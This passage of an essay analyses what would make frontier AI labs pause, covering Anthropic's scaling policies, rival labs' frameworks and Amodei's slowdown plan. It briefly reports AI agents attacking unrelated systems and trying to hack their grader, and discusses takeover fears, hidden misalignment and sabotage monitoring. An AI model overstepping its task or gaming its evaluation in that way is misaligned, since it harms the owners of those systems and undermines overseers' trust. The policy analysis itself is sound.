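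A commenter on Barnett's post had already rejected this kind of argument, because the upside is "still there in 20 years", when people will have had more time to learn how to build AGI safely. Another replied that the benefits could outweigh a major risk of extinction only for someone who discounts the future very heavily, and that doing so because you expect to die first is selfish. But most of the people who would die waiting are not AI executives, and wanting to save them is not selfish.

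We can roughly compare the deaths AGI might prevent with the risk that it causes extinction. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AGI would prevent half of those deaths from the day it was ready, which is a generous assumption. A 20-year delay would then lead to about 600 million more deaths, or 7.5% of the world's eight billion people. If we consider only the number of lives lost and ignore future generations, that delay is worthwhile as long as it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. A one-year delay would lead to 30 million more deaths and would need to cut the risk by only about 0.4 points.

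Deaths during a delay are therefore a strong objection to waiting 20 years if the risk is small or the extra time would not reduce it much, but a weak objection to a short delay. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept much longer delays, since extinction would prevent those generations from ever living.

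Some of the benefits do not depend on building AGI. OpenAI says that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments, and a halt to new models would leave the existing ones in use. One commenter on Barnett's post argued for delaying some benefits even after AGI arrives. The commenter wanted the first AGIs to work only on alignment and security, because any other use would waste time that people need to prepare for superintelligence. On that view, it would be dangerous for a lab to rush its first AGI into medical research.

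### Does a careful lab make its rivals safer or faster?

Amodei also makes the claim that Barnett's statement requires, writing that Anthropic's founders thought the company could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world without it. He thinks the risk depends on how developers train their models, how well they can see what happens inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

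Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that developers can make the risks much worse by mistake, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But "very small" looks optimistic for later systems, since Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Even if Amodei is right that the odds depend on people's choices, they depend on every developer's choices, and one careless company could undo the others' work.

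That is why Anthropic needs the "race to the top", its name for the idea that a careful, successful lab pushes its rivals to adopt better safety practices. Amodei says that rivals could copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and that good practices could attract talented people, so other companies would have to match them. He also says that published analyses of the risks could help the public oversee the industry. He denies that the strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

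Amodei's best example is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but the evidence is his own recollection, and Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic. It also seems likely to work best for practices that rivals can copy without giving up much. A rival might publish more safety research to win over a few engineers, but it would be much less willing to hold back a profitable model.

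Some critics doubt that Anthropic would make such sacrifices itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is real but comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf says Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but praising a rival's essay requires no sacrifice from them. A harsher critic, whose post is summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, concludes that Anthropic develops AI for commercial and strategic reasons rather than to reduce existential risk reliably, and accuses the company of opposing strict regulation while appearing to support it. If so, this undermines the race to the top, because Amodei's plan for the company included arguing for suitable public safeguards.

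The dispute is also about speed. Amodei accepts that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic is under strong pressure to move fast, as its share-offering documents show. According to Mills, the company says in them that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. But a month earlier, Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

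Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as racing to superintelligence in order to start a race to the top on safety, which draws its rivals into both races. Amodei would reject the claim that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so in his view the rivals are speeding up in exchange for safety practices that would not be good enough.

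Barnett also cites a footnote in which Amodei says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. This may be the most important point in the dispute, because if a lab just behind the leader could have most of the same influence on its rivals, taking the lead would mainly add speed, and the careful choice would be to follow closely. Amodei answers that a leading lab can do more to raise its rivals' standards, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Those sacrifices are evidence that the company is sometimes careful, but not that its rivals have become careful enough to make up for the time everyone has lost because of Anthropic's success.

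## What the labs say would make them stop

A month before Barnett's post, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. The policy sorted AI models into levels of danger, called AI Safety Levels, and set out the safeguards each level needed. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause until they were.

This stop condition concerns Anthropic's own models and safeguards, not the outside situation that Barnett asks about. A lab with excellent safeguards could pass every test in an RSP long after its only careless rival had shut down. A lab could also fail a test and have to pause while a careless rival continued, and this possibility eventually led Anthropic to change the policy.

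### Pauses with conditions attached

Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft the policy, argued in 2023 that it was a more workable way to pause than the six-month halt in that year's open letter. Anyone who wants a pause presumably has some idea of when it should end, so they should ask labs to write that condition into an RSP. He hoped events would go as follows:

1. Labs promise to stop scaling when their models reach certain dangerous capabilities, and to resume only when they meet set safety targets.
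2. Governments use these promises as the basis for law.
3. At first, labs mostly test whether a model is capable of taking over, since one that is too weak to do so is fairly safe whatever its goals.
4. Once a model might be capable of it, the lab has to understand the model well enough to show that it is not secretly misaligned. A lab that can't do this stays blocked, and has to move people from scaling to research on understanding models.

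Nobody knew what the test in the last step should be, so Hubinger wanted RSPs to leave an explicit gap for it. He also thought labs would accept limits on future models more easily than limits on models they were already selling. But a promise to limit future models becomes harder to keep once those models arrive and customers want them.

Simeon Campos, who posts as simeon_c, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) that Anthropic had skipped the first step of risk management by not stating how much risk is acceptable. American nuclear regulators require reactor designs with a theoretical chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Anthropic gave no such number, so outsiders could not show that it had broken its promise or changed its standard. Campos also objected to a "white knight clause", which let Anthropic loosen its rules if a reckless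 actor was about to cause a catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent.

Someone who replied to Hubinger argued that a company that pauses until it believes things are safe is under the same competitive pressure when it decides whether to resume, so an outside body should make that decision.

Later changes to the policy partly support the critics. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a broader requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a danger threshold. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to work out the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below. Anthropic had reasonable explanations, such as that fixed tests go out of date quickly, but the changes left more to its own judgement.

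### Giving up the unilateral pause

Anthropic made a much bigger change to its safety policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

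Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one lab paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. This could make the world less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

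The argument is sound if the other labs would carry on and the paused lab would lose its influence. But Anthropic could have kept its general promise and written a narrow exception for that case, much like the old white knight clause. Instead it gave up the promise before it had needed the exception. Giving up the promise also weakened the first step of Hubinger's plan, in which labs make firm promises that governments can turn into law.

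An appendix sets out what Anthropic still promises. Two of the promises concern "highly capable" models, defined in this version as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | It will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
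| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | It will match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |

These conditions are closer to Barnett's than the 2023 conditions were, because they depend on what other labs are doing. But they leave out the most likely situation, in which several labs are close together and at least one cannot show that its models are safe. Anthropic promises no delay in that case. Amodei says that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes the first condition unlikely to be met, and a single careless competitor is enough to rule out the second.

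Another provision of the same policy resembles Barnett's demand. It applies if Anthropic decides that the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies carrying on partly by pointing to the danger from other labs. Anthropic must then explain in its Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report, whereas normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. This would be a real explanation of why Anthropic was still building, but Anthropic only has to give it after deciding for itself that the risk is high.

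In April Anthropic added that it might also pause in cases the three promises do not cover. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps the promises and says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. Barnett's sample statement uses almost the same phrase, but he tied it to specific observations about the world, and Anthropic names none.

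### A threshold without a pause

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its new policy's threshold for automated research. Under the July wording, a lab can meet this threshold when it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold on its own, but it was uncertain.

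The policy does not require a pause at this point. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for signs of problems such as sabotage by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and more thorough tests of its models' alignment. The tougher measures are on the policy's list for the whole industry, and include a strong argument that even a malicious insider with full access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

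Anthropic deserves some credit for acting on a forecast, because by the time benchmark results show that progress has sped up, the research behind it has already happened. But Anthropic redacted the forecasts METR had seen, so METR could not publish them, and Zinner found no announcement of the decision outside the investor filing. The public therefore knows that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold, but not how far past it Anthropic expects to go or how soon.

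### Conditions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it would stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. This is more specific than most of what the labs have written since, but it depends on OpenAI judging a rival to be both ahead and trustworthy, which it has a strong incentive not to do.

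OpenAI's later Preparedness Framework works more like an RSP. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI says it would halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it had worked out adequate safeguards. It also says it may relax its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, though it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge what it was doing. Google DeepMind similarly warned in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards are worth much less unless other labs adopt them too. The three labs' safety policies therefore depend partly on one another, which makes it more important to know exactly what each lab would do if the others stopped.

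### The call for tools to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated research might speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

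The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 extinction statement. Stephanie Chan of Google mentioned Demis Hassabis among the AI leaders who had publicly supported being able to slow down.

The letter's signatories ask for a way to slow down but don't say when anyone should use it. This probably helped the letter attract so many signatures, since people who disagree about whether to slow down now can agree that it should be possible later. The letter also confirms part of Barnett's diagnosis. The signatories say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to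 coordinate before the government got involved.

### Amodei's plan

Two months later Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. He said he had been convinced by the sudden acceleration of AI research since the summer and by an incident involving a swarm of OpenAI's agents. The agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including some belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

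Barnett wanted labs to list observations like these, but Amodei named them after they had happened. If Anthropic had said in 2025 that either would lead it to slow down, outsiders could have watched for them and held it to its word.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab gives outside experts, such as METR's, the same sort of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and has since begun working with such evaluators.
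2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

The first step matters most for Barnett's purposes because a lab that says it would stop if its rivals stopped needs a way to know whether they have. An evaluator inside each lab could provide one. But Amodei also wants to preserve the American lead over China, which he puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Democracies would lose that lead if they slowed down for longer than that without an agreement with China, which limits what the first two steps can achieve by themselves.

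In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says that this is far too little time. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence, so an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. A lab could be as specific about what should make it stop development as Lifland is about what should restart it.

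### Support, and a lawsuit

Other industry leaders quickly joined Amodei's call, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Axios named Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Hassabis among them. The investor David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, challenged the labs to slow down without waiting for the government.

Sacks had a point, since a single lab can train its next model more slowly whenever it likes. But it cannot easily make its rivals slow down by itself, and Amodei's second and third steps were meant to do that. For a while Anthropic seemed unwilling to go beyond the first step. Mowshowitz concluded from its October share-offering documents that it would accept embedded evaluators but would not otherwise limit its pace unless the rest of the industry did.

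Joint action has legal risks. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

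The lawsuit also complicates Barnett's proposal. If several labs announced that they would stop when the others did, a plaintiff could present the announcements as an offer and its acceptance, even if the labs had made no agreement. Clear guidance from regulators would help, because without it a lab's lawyers have a good excuse for keeping its conditions for stopping vague.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

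At the end of November, Anthropic slowed down a little on its own. It delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and the company wanted better security and alignment first. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

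The company's shares rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors punish a lab for a short delay.

Anthropic made a second commitment, which it calls an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days, so that AI systems cannot build their own successors without people understanding what is happening.

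Lifland has estimated what these measures would achieve. In his model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is somewhat too low. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up as progress accelerates, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are midpoints of very wide ranges.

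Häggström is scathing about the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes that only six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, in which case six such waits would gain 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do, and he wants the labs to stop unilaterally and raise awareness.

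Roger Dearnaley defends Anthropic in the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He writes that if things have an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead and only 60% with someone else there, stopping alone is a bad bet. That would follow if the two figures were right, but they leave out how much Anthropic's presence speeds up everyone else. Dearnaley adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may prove more valuable than the delay.

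Another commenter asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage. A third replied that someone inside Anthropic would expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle the question more reliably if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

### "We would stop"

In the same November essay, Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He makes no exception for the case where rivals continue, which is surprising given Anthropic's policy, since the company had argued in February that stopping alone could leave the world less safe. That argument would apply even if nobody could build AI safely, because other labs might still try. Either Amodei would stop anyway, in which case Anthropic accepts that some risks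 are wrong to take whatever others do, or his promise has an unstated exception.

It is also hard to say what would change his mind. He believes that safe AI is possible, and a failed attempt can't disprove this, because the next method might work. Hubinger admits that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence, but this has not stopped it. The attack by OpenAI's agents persuaded Amodei to slow down, but not to stop. Dearnaley takes him to mean that Anthropic would stop only if it thought doom was inevitable. On that reading, the company could believe disaster was more likely than not and still continue.

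The "we" who would have to change their minds are Anthropic's leaders. Under the scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision about risk. Embedded evaluators can tell them, and perhaps the public, that something is wrong, but cannot make them stop. Amodei wants a law that would let the government block the training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, which would give the decision to people who don't own shares in the company. Lifland supports this, but expects disputes over judgement calls because the science of measuring these risks is immature.

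Anthropic could make the promise much more useful without waiting for a law. For example, it could say that it will stop training more capable models if, by a certain date, outside evaluators still cannot tell a deliberately misaligned model from an ordinary one. Standard alignment tests have already failed to tell them apart, so this condition might be met quite soon.
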